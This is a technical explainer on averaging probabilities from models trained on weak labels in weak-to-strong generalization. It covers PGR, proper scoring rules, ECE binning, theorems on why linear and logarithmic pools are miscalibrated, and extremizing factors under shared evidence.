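# Combining models trained on weak labels, and what averaging their probabilities does to calibration

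## Weak labels, students and calibration

A capable model trained on the labels of a less capable one often becomes more accurate than its labeller. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) named this effect in experiments at OpenAI, where the less capable model stood in for people who may one day have to train systems whose work they cannot check. Pooling, a much older practice, merges several probabilities for the same event into one in the hope that their separate errors cancel. The two can be combined by training several models on weak labels, averaging their probabilities and acting on the average. That average can be right more often than any single model and still be overconfident or underconfident, so accuracy and calibration need separate tests.

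### Supervisors, students and the gap between them

A weak supervisor is a small model, a person or a hand-written rule whose imperfect labels are used to train a more capable model, the student. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a small pretrained language model on true answers, then used it to label new examples. Their student was a larger pretrained model trained on these labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on the true answers. Its score, which they call the strong ceiling, approximates the best the student could do on the task.

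A student can beat the source of its labels, perhaps because it learned a good deal in pretraining and only needs the labels to indicate which of its existing concepts applies. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment on open models, offers a Bayesian explanation in which the labels fit the supervisor's flawed rules of thumb better than they fit the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth. However, the errors in weak labels depend on the example rather than occurring at random, so every student trained on the same labels sees the same wrong answers on the same examples.

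The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor answers 70% of test questions correctly, the student 82% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has closed 12 points of a 20-point gap, so its PGR is 0.6. A PGR of 1 means that weak labels did as well as true ones. A student that copied its supervisor exactly, including its mistakes, would score 0, and one that did worse than its supervisor would score below 0. When the gap is narrow, small changes in the student's accuracy have a large effect on PGR. With a supervisor at 88% and a ceiling at 90%, one percentage point changes it by 0.5. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent a week tuning earlier methods by hand on chat-preference data, and their best PGR was 0.23. A team of AI agents with unlimited attempts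 at the scoring interface reached 0.97 on the same problem.

PGR does not measure confidence. Burns and colleagues computed it from accuracy, and EleutherAI from ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Moving every probability halfway towards 0.5 changes neither measure. To keep the student from copying its supervisor too closely, an auxiliary confidence loss mixes the weak label with the student's own current answer, rounded to 0 or 1. If the two are weighted equally and the student leans towards yes, a weak label of 0.6 becomes a training target of 0.8. This may well raise accuracy, and with it PGR, but the move from 0.6 to 0.8 reflects no new evidence about the question.

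### Where the combining happens

Experiments on "ensembles" in weak-to-strong training cover three different arrangements, and it is easy to take results about one for results about another.

Several supervisors can label data for one student. *EnsemW2S* (2025) combines weak language models into a single labeller, and a student trained on the combined labels outperforms one trained on a single weak model's labels. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) uses a set of specialised supervisors and tries to select the most suitable one. Both methods end with one student that gives a single probability, so there are no student probabilities to average.

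Several students can also learn from one supervisor's labels. They then differ only in what the trainer varies, such as the random seed or the pretrained model they start from. Wen and colleagues' agents devised a method that trains 16 students with different seeds under a single weak teacher, drops the highest and lowest 15% of their outputs, and averages the rest.

Finally, each student can have its own supervisor. The students then also learn from different mistakes, so averaging their probabilities can cancel more of their errors if the supervisors err on different examples.

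The main question is about pooling students, whether or not they share a supervisor. Much published work pools supervisors instead, and its results apply to pooled students only under certain conditions. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, describe a case where they apply exactly. If the student is a linear learner whose settings do not depend on the labels, such as ridge regression on fixed features, training one student on a weighted average of the supervisors' labels gives the same predictions as training a student on each supervisor's labels and averaging the students' predictions with the same weights. Fine-tuning a whole neural network is not linear in this sense, so for language models the evidence from pooled supervisors is only suggestive.

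Li and Cai also distinguish between benchmarks that are easily confused. A student may beat the combined labels it learned from without beating the best single supervisor, and beating either does not imply that it matches a student trained on true labels. A claim that pooling helps therefore means little unless it names the benchmark.

### Calibration and accuracy

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of the questions to which it assigns 0.8, 80% should have the answer yes. The table compares four invented models on the same 100 yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer yes. Models A, B and C sort the questions into the same two groups of 50, one with 45 yes answers and the other with 5, and differ only in the probabilities they assign to each group. Model D gives every question the same probability.

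| Model | Probabilities for the two groups | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration part | Informativeness part | Logarithmic score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, calibrated and informative | 0.90 and 0.10 | 90% | 0.090 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.325 | 0 |
| B, underconfident | 0.60 and 0.40 | 90% | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.160 | 0.551 | 0.30 |
| C, overconfident | 0.99 and 0.01 | 90% | 0.098 | 0.008 | 0.160 | 0.470 | 0.09 |
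| D, calibrated but uninformative | 0.50 and 0.50 | 50% (guessing) | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |

Model B is exactly as accurate as model A, but anyone who took its 0.60 literally would hedge against a 40% risk when the real risk is 10%. Model D's probabilities are perfectly calibrated but useless. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) describe the same problem in forecasts that merely repeat the historical average. Such forecasts are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning that they are not concentrated on particular outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery say a forecast should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

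### Scores for probabilities

Accuracy cannot distinguish A from B because it treats probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 the same, but a proper score can. A score is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The two most widely used strictly proper scores are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The Brier score is the squared difference (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Both are averaged over questions, and lower is better.

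Scoring conventions vary between sources. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so higher is better, and their Brier score sums over both outcomes, which doubles its size on yes-or-no questions. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most of the recent literature has switched to treating lower scores as better. The forecasting site Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score.

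One line of algebra shows why the Brier score is proper. If the answer is yes with frequency q and the forecast is p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster controls only the first term, which vanishes when p = q. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) uses the same identity to split the score of a whole set of forecasts. Group the questions by stated probability. Write w for a group's share of the questions, q for the frequency of yes within it and b for the frequency of yes overall. Then

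Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − b)² + b(1 − b)

The first sum measures calibration, which is how far the stated probabilities are from the observed frequencies. The second measures informativeness, which is how well the forecasts separate questions with different chances of a yes, and it lowers the score. The last term depends only on the questions. Meteorologists call the three terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. In the table the last term is 0.25, so model B scores 0.090 − 0.160 + 0.250 = 0.180.

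Poor calibration can cancel out the whole benefit of good information. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, constructs an example with six equally common kinds of event, whose true probabilities run from 0.05 to 0.55 in steps of 0.10. The forecaster states the first five correctly but says 1 instead of 0.55 for the sixth. In the Brier score, the penalty for poor calibration is about 0.034 and the benefit from informativeness is about 0.029, so the forecaster does worse than someone who says 0.30 every time.

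Keeping the parts separate is useful because only the calibration part is easy to repair. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that this part equals the improvement from replacing each stated probability with the frequency observed when the model stated it. Replacing model B's 0.60 with 0.90 turns it into model A, but no such replacement helps model D. According to the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert, statistical correction can in principle always enforce reliability (calibration), but it cannot improve resolution. In practice, the correction needs true answers, which are scarce when the labels are weak.

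Every proper score splits in this way, but the scores weigh the parts differently. Model C's overconfidence adds 0.008 to its Brier score, less than a tenth of the 0.090 that model B's underconfidence adds. With the logarithmic score, model C's overconfidence adds well over half as much as model B's underconfidence, about 0.14 against 0.23, because each wrong answer at 0.99 adds 4.6 to the total. Researchers studying the same pool can therefore reach different conclusions about whether its calibration is a serious problem simply because they use different scores.

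### Expected calibration error and its bins

Machine-learning papers more often report the expected calibration error (ECE). Calculating it involves sorting predictions into bins by stated probability, taking the gap in each bin between the average probability and the observed frequency, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Many papers apply it to the model's confidence in its chosen answer and compare that with accuracy. ECE is easy to interpret, because it is the average size of these gaps, which for model B is 30 percentage points. It is not a proper score, since models A and D both get a perfect zero.

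The measured calibration error also depends on the bins. Suppose one bin runs from 0.6 to 0.7 and holds equal numbers of forecasts at 0.62 and 0.68, with observed frequencies of 0.52 and 0.78 respectively. Each kind of forecast is off by 0.10, but the bin's average forecast and overall frequency are both 0.65, so its measured error is zero. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that with unlimited data, binning can only lower the apparent error. With limited data, narrow bins overstate the error. If a perfectly calibrated model predicts 0.70, the gap between forecast and frequency in bins of ten predictions will average about 0.11 by chance alone.

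ECE can be especially sensitive to the choice of bins when language models state their confidence in a few round numbers. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins, because most of the model's stated confidences were at a few values such as 95 and 100. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) reviews research showing that bins with equal numbers of predictions reduce the bias, though some researchers find that flexible binning still ranks models inconsistently. Small differences in ECE between papers that use different bins and test sets are best ignored.

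The calibration of a student trained on weak labels depends first on its supervisor, whose labels are often probabilities themselves. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that, for yes-or-no tasks, the student's ECE lies within √(1 − e^(−d)) of the supervisor's, where d is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, a standard measure of disagreement. The bound is loose. A divergence of 0.01 allows the two ECEs to differ by 0.10, and a divergence of 0.1 allows 0.31, so the bound constrains only students that nearly copy their supervisors. In the paper's experiments on small language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, larger students tended to have larger calibration errors. If that holds more widely, students that recover more of the performance gap may also have probabilities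 that need more correction.

### Two ways to average

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, review the standard ways to merge several probabilities into one. The linear pool is their weighted arithmetic mean:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, with weights that sum to 1

The logarithmic pool, which they call geometric, is the weighted geometric mean. Geometric means of the probabilities for yes and for no do not generally sum to one, so a rescaling step follows. For two outcomes the result has a simpler form. Convert each probability to log odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), take the weighted mean and convert back:

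ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = w₁ ln(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ ÷ (1 − pₙ))

The choice between linear and logarithmic pooling hardly matters when opinions are moderate. Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* opens with three epidemiologists who put the chance of eradicating polio by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. With equal weights, the linear pool gives 50% and the logarithmic pool gives 49%.

If one student gives a probability of 0.99 and another gives 0.50, the linear pool is (0.99 + 0.50) ÷ 2 = 0.745. For the logarithmic pool, the odds are 99 to 1 and 1 to 1, their geometric mean is √99 ≈ 9.95, and the pooled probability is 9.95 ÷ 10.95 ≈ 0.91. The implied risk of error is about one in four for the linear pool and one in eleven for the logarithmic pool. If the confident student moves from 0.99 to 0.999, the linear pool rises only to 0.7495, while the logarithmic pool rises to 0.97. Both pools stay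 above 0.5 and so predict yes, which means a test of accuracy would score them identically on this question.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that linear pooling is far more common, even though logarithmic pooling has often performed better in practice. The probabilities alone are not enough to choose between them. One student's 0.50 may reflect a lack of any information about the question, in which case it should barely dilute the confident student's prediction, or it may reflect real evidence for a no that the confident student's prediction doesn't take into account.

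A pool of students trained on weak labels should be more accurate than both the weak supervisor and a single student. Only the comparison with a single student tests pooling, since a pool can beat the supervisor just because each of its members does. The pool's probabilities should also be calibrated, so that when it gives a probability of 0.9, the answer is yes nine times in ten.

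## Averaging probabilities or averaging log odds: what the theorems show

Even when every member is perfectly calibrated, a linear pool is miscalibrated if the members ever disagree, and a logarithmic pool usually is too.

### Two forecasters with one signal each

Suppose the answer to a question is equally likely to be yes or no. Two forecasters each receive a private signal that matches the true answer 80% of the time, and the signals' errors are independent. By Bayes' rule, a forecaster should give yes a probability of 0.8 if their signal points to yes and 0.2 if it points to no. Both forecasters are then calibrated.

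| The two forecasts | Share of questions | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Frequency of yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 34% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 94.1% |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 32% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 34% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 5.9% |

If the answer is yes, both signals point to yes with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the answer is no, both point to yes with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. When both forecasters say 0.8, the answer is therefore yes with probability 0.64 ÷ 0.68, or 94.1%. Both pools still give 0.8, because an average always lies within the range of its inputs. The second signal is new evidence, but averaging gives the same result as if it merely repeated the first.

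Averaging still lowers the expected Brier score, from 0.160 for one forecaster to 0.131 for the average. Replacing the average's forecasts of 0.8 and 0.2 with the true frequencies lowers the score further, to 0.118. This second reduction, about 0.014, is the calibration part of the average's score.

Pooling does not change accuracy. When the forecasters agree, they are right 94.1% of the time. When they disagree, the pool's answer is a guess that is right half the time, so the pool is right on 80% of questions overall, the same as one forecaster. The pool is better only because its probabilities distinguish the questions on which the signals agree from those on which they conflict.

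If both forecasters had seen the same signal, 0.8 would have been the right answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two forecasters each see one toss come up heads, and each puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The right combined probability is 2/3 if they saw the same toss and 3/4 if they saw different tosses. Since the forecasts are identical in the two cases, no formula that uses only the forecasts can be right in both.

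### Why an average of calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that for yes-or-no events, a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness whenever the weights are positive and sum to one and the forecasts differ at least some of the time. The forecasts don't have to be independent.

A short proof compares squares. As before, y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, pᵢ is member i's forecast, and p is the linear pool.

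1. Among the questions on which a calibrated member states a given pᵢ, y averages pᵢ. Over all questions, the mean of y × pᵢ therefore equals the mean of pᵢ².
2. Since p is the weighted average of the pᵢ, the mean of y × p equals the weighted average of the means of pᵢ².
3. If the pool were calibrated too, the mean of y × p would equal the mean of p².
4. The square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares unless all the numbers are equal. The members sometimes differ, so the pool cannot be calibrated.

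The proof also gives the direction of the error. Write D for the members' disagreement, which is the mean over questions of Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p)². The difference between the two sides in the last step is exactly D, so

mean of (y − p) × p = D

The pool's average forecast matches the overall frequency of yes. A positive D therefore means that the pool is, on the whole, underconfident, with yes more common than forecast when the forecast is high and less common than forecast when it is low. In the two-signal example, the forecasters disagree on 32% of questions, and on those questions each is 0.3 away from the average, so D = 0.32 × 0.09 ≈ 0.029.

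Hora had proved a related theorem in 2004 for continuous quantities such as tomorrow's temperature, where each forecaster gives a probability density. If two different density forecasts are calibrated, any weighted average of them with positive weights is uncalibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan (2013), in *Combining predictive distributions*, combined the two results into one theorem that covers any number of members and shows the direction of the error.

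Gneiting and Ranjan's argument uses the probability that a forecast gave to values up to and including the one that occurred. If the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees and the forecast gave a 70% chance of 20 degrees or less, this number is 0.7. For a calibrated forecaster, these numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their variance is 1/12. The linear pool's number is the weighted average of its members' numbers. Averaging quantities that are not perfectly correlated reduces their variance, so the pool's variance is below 1/12. Outcomes therefore fall near the middle of the pool's forecast distribution too often, which means the distribution is too wide, or "overdispersed" in their terms. For yes-or-no events, they use a slightly modified version of the number and prove that this kind of calibration is equivalent to the ordinary kind.

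Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, measures the underconfidence by comparing the pool's actual Brier score with its implied score, which is the score expected if its probabilities were correct. For a forecast p, the implied score is p(1 − p). In the two-signal example, the average has an actual score of 0.131 and an implied score of 0.189. The gap of 0.058 is 2D, because averaging lowers the actual score by D and raises the implied score by D.

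The same arithmetic applies when the members are overconfident, meaning that they score worse than their probabilities imply. Averaging shifts the gap by 2D towards underconfidence. A pool of overconfident students therefore stays overconfident if they rarely disagree, while the right amount of disagreement would cancel their overconfidence. Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why linear pooling does well in practice, since the distributions people average are often too narrow to begin with.

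### The beta-transformed linear pool

Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy is to average first and then pass the result through an adjustable curve:

pooled probability = B(w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ)

B is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β, that control its shape. With both at 1 the formula reduces to the linear pool. Equal values above 1 push the average away from 0.5, equal values below 1 pull it towards 0.5, and unequal values also correct a tilt towards yes or no. For example, when α = β = 3, the curve is

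B(p) = 10p³ − 15p⁴ + 6p⁵

This turns 0.8 into 0.942 and leaves 0.5 alone, which is almost exactly the correction that the two-signal example needs.

The weights and parameters have to be fitted to questions with known answers. Gneiting and Ranjan's 2011 preprint of *Combining Predictive Distributions* tests the method on density forecasts, starting with a simulation in which three calibrated forecasters predict a number that depends on several factors. All three know one of the factors, and each knows another that the others do not. The preprint fits the pools on 500 cases and tests them on another 500. It also tests them on forecasts of the daily maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport, derived from eight runs of a weather model. The table gives logarithmic scores on the test cases, with the sign reversed so that lower is better.

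| Test | Best single member | Linear pool | Beta-transformed pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 500 cases | 1.992 | 1.922 | 1.886 |
| Seattle temperature, 559 days | 2.041 | 2.010 | 1.960 |

In both tests, the linear pool scores better than every member despite being too wide, and correcting its width improves the score further. This further gain is about half the pool's lead over the best member in the simulation, and larger than that lead in the temperature data. In a third test, on daily S&P 500 returns, the correction improves the score by only 0.001. The linear pool there is only slightly too wide, and one of its two members has most of the weight.

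The errors in fitting extra parameters can outweigh the benefit when there are few true answers to fit them on, as is usual with weak labels. Gneiting and Ranjan accept that the plain average may be the better choice in that case, despite its theoretical shortcomings.

### What averaging guarantees

The linear pool never has a worse Brier score than the weighted mean of its members' scores. To see why, split each member's error into two parts:

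pᵢ − y = (pᵢ − p) + (p − y)

Square both sides and take the weighted average over the members. The cross term disappears because the differences pᵢ − p average to zero, which leaves

(p − y)² = Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − y)² − Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − p)²

The left side is the pool's score, and the right side is the members' mean score minus their disagreement on that question. The identity holds for every question, whatever the answer, even if the members aren't calibrated. In the two-signal example, it gives 0.160 − 0.029 = 0.131. Krüger proves the same identity for a wide family of scores that includes the Brier score.

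The logarithmic score is outside that family, but a similar guarantee holds. Because −ln p is convex, its value at the models' average probability is never higher than the average of its values at their individual probabilities. With this score, the size of the gain depends on which outcome occurs.

The mean of the members' scores can be an easy benchmark to beat. In the earlier table of invented models, model A predicts 0.90 or 0.10, is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.090, while model D always predicts 0.50 and scores 0.250. Their average prediction is 0.70 or 0.30 and scores 0.130, which is better than the mean score of 0.170 but worse than model A alone. The average beats the best member only if the disagreement is larger than the best member's lead over the mean. Here the disagreement is 0.040 and the lead is 0.080.

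In *Forecast combinations*, a review of more than fifty years of research, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) likewise warn that inaccurate members can harm a simple average. But they also report that equal weights often do better in practice than sophisticated weights that should be better in theory. Students that differ only in their random seed are likely to have similar scores, so beating their mean score is much the same as beating a typical student. Picking the best student would in any case require true answers.

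Averaging does not guarantee the same for accuracy. Suppose three students give "yes" probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.10, and the answer is yes. Two of the three are right, but the average of all three is 0.40, so the pool predicts no. If this happens often enough, the pool will be right less often than its average member even though its Brier score is better.

### The case for the linear pool

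The linear pool gives consistent answers when outcomes are merged or split. The table extends an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* with two forecasts of tomorrow's weather, adding the linear pool and a version with merged outcomes.

| | Sunny | Cloudy | Rainy | Sunny, if cloudy and rainy are merged first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 60% | 36% | 4% | 60% |
| Forecaster 2 | 75% | 5% | 20% | 75% |
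| Linear pool | 67.5% | 20.5% | 12% | 67.5% |
| Logarithmic pool | 75% | 15% | 10% | 68% |

The logarithmic pool gives sun a 75% chance when the forecasters assign probabilities to sun, cloud and rain, but only 68% when they are asked just whether it will be sunny, although neither has changed their mind. The forecasters disagree about how to divide bad weather between cloud and rain. This disagreement lowers the total of the geometric means for cloud and rain, so rescaling the probabilities to sum to 100% raises the chance of sun. The same problem can arise when a multiple-choice question is reduced to whether one particular option is correct.

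*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) cites a 1980 theorem that, with more than two outcomes, the linear pool is the only method that computes an event's pooled probability solely from the members' probabilities for that event and also preserves any forecast on which all members agree.

The linear pool is also safer when one member is confidently wrong. Suppose nine students give the correct answer a probability of 0.9 and the tenth gives it one in a trillion. The linear pool gives 0.81. The logarithmic pool gives 0.31, because the tenth student's log odds of about −28 outweigh the other nine's log odds of about 2.2 each. If a member gives exactly zero, the logarithmic pool also gives zero, unless another member gives exactly one, which makes the pool undefined.

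The linear pool's probability for the correct answer is at least wᵢpᵢ for every member i. With n equally weighted members, its logarithmic score therefore cannot be worse than the best member's by more than ln n, which is 0.69 for two members and 2.3 for ten. The logarithmic pool has no such limit. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) gives an example in which one expert assigns the true outcome a minuscule probability and another assigns it 0.5. As the first expert's probability shrinks, the pool's loss grows without bound, while the second expert's stays the same. A method that learns the weights from past performance can lose so much in the first round that it never catches up.

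### The case for the logarithmic pool

A calibrated member would almost never give a probability of one in a trillion to something that then happens. For this reason, *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* assumes calibrated members and gives an algorithm for learning their weights. The gap between the algorithm's expected total loss and that of the best fixed weights grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number of rounds. This result still holds under some miscalibration, as long as no member understates a probability by more than a constant factor. Near-zero forecasts are therefore mainly a danger when members are badly overconfident.

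If the members are calibrated, their confident forecasts deserve the extra influence. In another example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing and gives the three beds 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%. The other looks under the second bed, also sees nothing and gives 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. Their combined evidence nearly proves that the monster is under the third bed. The linear pool gives that bed 49.98%, the same as each expert, while the logarithmic pool gives it 94.6%. The property that makes the linear pool consistent when outcomes are merged also prevents it from using what the experts know about the other two beds.

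The logarithmic pool also fits with Bayesian updating, a property called external Bayesianity. Suppose all members learn a new fact and agree on how strongly it favours yes. The pooled forecast should be the same whether they update before or after pooling. The logarithmic pool meets this requirement when its weights sum to one, because Bayes' rule then adds the same number to the weighted mean of the log odds as it adds to each member's log odds.

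The linear pool fails this test. Suppose the two forecasters' private signals conflict, so that one forecaster says 0.8 and the other 0.2. Both then see a third signal that points to yes, is also right 80% of the time, and is independent of the other two. This multiplies each forecaster's odds by four.

| | Pool first, then update | Update first, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.50, then 0.80 | 0.94 and 0.50, then 0.72 |
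| Logarithmic pool | 0.50, then 0.80 | 0.94 and 0.50, then 0.80 |

The correct probability is 0.80, because the two private signals cancel and leave only the third. The logarithmic pool gives this value in either order, but the linear pool gives it only if pooling comes first. The right-hand column applies to members that have already taken in a good deal of shared evidence.

### The best pool in the worst case depends on the score

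Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) connect each pool to a proper score. In their setup, an agent has to report one probability and will be paid according to a proper score. Knowing nothing about the subject, the agent hires several experts and pays each of them a weighted share of the same score for their own forecast. The agent's profit is the score of the reported probability minus the weighted mean of the experts' scores. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that exactly one report maximizes the agent's worst-case profit. That report is the linear pool under the Brier score and the logarithmic pool under the logarithmic score. With that report, the profit is the same whatever happens, and it is positive unless the experts all agree.

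The earlier forecasts of 0.99 and 0.50 illustrate the theorem. Their linear pool is 0.745, and their logarithmic pool is about 0.91. The table shows how much each pool improves on the mean of the two members' scores.

| Score | Pool | Improvement if yes | Improvement if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | Linear | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Brier | Logarithmic | 0.117 | −0.211 |
| Logarithmic | Linear | 0.057 | 1.283 |
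| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | 0.256 | 0.256 |

Under the Brier score, the linear pool always does at least as well as its members' average score, but the logarithmic pool can do worse. Under the logarithmic score, both pools always do at least as well as that average, and the logarithmic pool has the better worst case. Someone who cares about the difference between probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001 should probably use the logarithmic score, which is a reason to use the logarithmic pool too.

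The theorem is a weaker recommendation than it may sound, because its benchmark is the score of a member chosen at random and it assumes nothing about what the members know. When both forecasters in the two-signal example say 0.8, reporting 0.8 gives the highest guaranteed profit, which is zero. Reporting 0.941 would score better on average, but the agent would lose money whenever the answer was no. An aggregator who knows that the signals are independent should accept that risk.

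Another argument for the logarithmic pool relies on Kullback–Leibler divergence, but it does not favour either pool because the divergence is asymmetric. The logarithmic pool is the closest single forecast to the members' forecasts when average divergence is measured in one direction, and, as Krüger points out, the linear pool is the closest when it is measured in the other.

### The logarithmic pool is usually uncalibrated too

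The two-signal example shows that calibrated members can produce an uncalibrated logarithmic pool. A variant of the earlier proof extends this to many other cases. It replaces the multiplier p with the pool's log odds, which are the weighted mean of the members' log odds. If the members and the pool were all calibrated, the mean of the pool's probability times its log odds would equal the weighted average of the same quantity for the members. For probabilities between about 0.09 and 0.91, this product is a strictly convex function of the log odds. If calibrated members all stay within that range and sometimes disagree, the two averages cannot be equal, so the pool is uncalibrated. The error is again towards underconfidence. The proof does not cover more extreme forecasts.

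Gneiting and Ranjan's preprint describes a broader conjecture by Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera about formulas that transform the members' probabilities, average them with weights that sum to one and transform the result back. According to the conjecture, no such formula gives the correct probability in light of all the members' forecasts when the members are distinct and each makes ideal use of its own information. Dawid and his colleagues proved this in several special cases. Gneiting and Ranjan proved a version for continuous quantities and expect the conjecture to hold for yes-or-no events.

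The restriction on the weights is essential. The preprint gives an example with two forecasters where a formula of this type is exactly right, but each forecaster's weight is greater than one. The two-signal example is similar. A forecast of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, and since the signals are independent, the correct combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94.1%. This is the same as adding the two forecasts in log odds with a weight of one each, whereas the logarithmic pool gives each a weight of one half. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* describes the logarithmic pool as the belief of a hypothetical expert whose evidence is as strong as the average of the members' evidence. That belief is right if the members all have the same evidence, but too cautious if each has evidence the others lack.

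## How far a pooled probability should be pushed from the average

Forecasters often correct an underconfident pool by extremizing it, which means moving the pooled probability further from a reference point. The usual method multiplies the pool's log odds by a factor d. If d = 2, a pooled probability of 0.80 becomes 0.94. The right factor depends on why the pool is underconfident and on how much evidence its members share.

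### Random error and partial knowledge

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, trace the underconfidence of averaged forecasts to random error and partial knowledge. Random error tends to pull the average towards 0.5 because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. Suppose the evidence justifies a probability of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1. One forecaster states these odds, another overstates them fourfold and a third understates them fourfold, giving probabilities of 0.95, 0.987 and 0.826. The understatement moves the probability further than the overstatement because there is little room above 0.95, so the mean is only 0.921. Multiplying the mean's log odds by 1.2 brings it back to 0.95.

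The median of these forecasts is already 0.95, and averaging their log odds also gives 0.95. Baron and colleagues say that the mean of the log odds only "arguably" escapes the problem, and the caution is reasonable, because this method requires errors that are symmetric in log odds. Forecasts of 0.92, 0.95 and 0.98 have errors that are symmetric in probability, and averaging their log odds gives 0.957, slightly too high.

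When forecasters each know different parts of the evidence, the mean, the median and the mean of the log odds are all underconfident. As in the two-signal example, each forecaster is suitably cautious given their own evidence, but the combined evidence justifies more confidence. A logarithmic pool therefore still needs extremizing, even if averaging has removed its members' random errors.

Baron and colleagues correct for both problems with one curve, which is equivalent to multiplying the log odds by d:

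extremized probability = pᵈ ÷ (pᵈ + (1 − p)ᵈ)

The mean and the median need different values of d. Random error distorts the mean but not the median, so comparing the two values can help show how much of the underconfidence comes from each source.

### From a factor of 1 to a factor of n

Bayes' rule gives the exact factor in two extreme cases. Suppose yes and no are equally likely at the start, and n forecasters each see one signal. A signal multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the signal is if the answer is yes than if it is no. The odds start at 1, so each forecaster's odds equal the likelihood ratio of their own signal. If the signals are conditionally independent, meaning that their errors are unrelated once the answer is fixed, the likelihood ratios multiply and the log odds add up:

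combined log odds = L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ = n × mean log odds

The mean log odds should therefore be multiplied by n, so two independent forecasts of 0.8 combine to 0.941, as in the earlier example. This holds even if some signals are more informative than others. If all n forecasters have seen the same evidence, each already gives the right probability, and the factor is 1.

Ten forecasts of 0.6 justify a probability of 0.6 if the forecasters share all their evidence and 0.983 if they share none. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* reports more generally that when forecasters use different information accurately, a pool that always stays strictly between the lowest and highest forecast, as means and medians do, can never make full use of what they know.

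### Overlapping information

Most groups fall between these extremes. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016) treat the evidence about a question as many small pieces, positive if they favour yes and negative if they favour no. The answer is yes if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces and works out the probability that the full total is positive. A forecaster's information includes only the pieces they use, so two people who read the same article but notice different things have different information.

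In the symmetric version of the model, every forecaster uses a share δ of the total evidence, and any two forecasters have a fraction λ of their evidence in common. Satopää and colleagues average probits rather than log odds. A probit converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, and behaves much like log odds but makes the algebra simpler. The best forecast multiplies the mean probit by

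g × √(1 − δ) ÷ √(1 − gδ), where g = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)λ)

g works like an effective number of separate forecasters, equal to n when they share nothing and 1 when they share everything. The table gives the factor for some invented groups.

| Evidence in common (λ) | 2 forecasters with 5% of the evidence each | 2 forecasters with 40% each | 10 forecasters with 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.05 | 3.46 | 13.8 |
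| 20% | 1.70 | 2.24 | 3.84 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 1.51 | 1.86 |
| 90% | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

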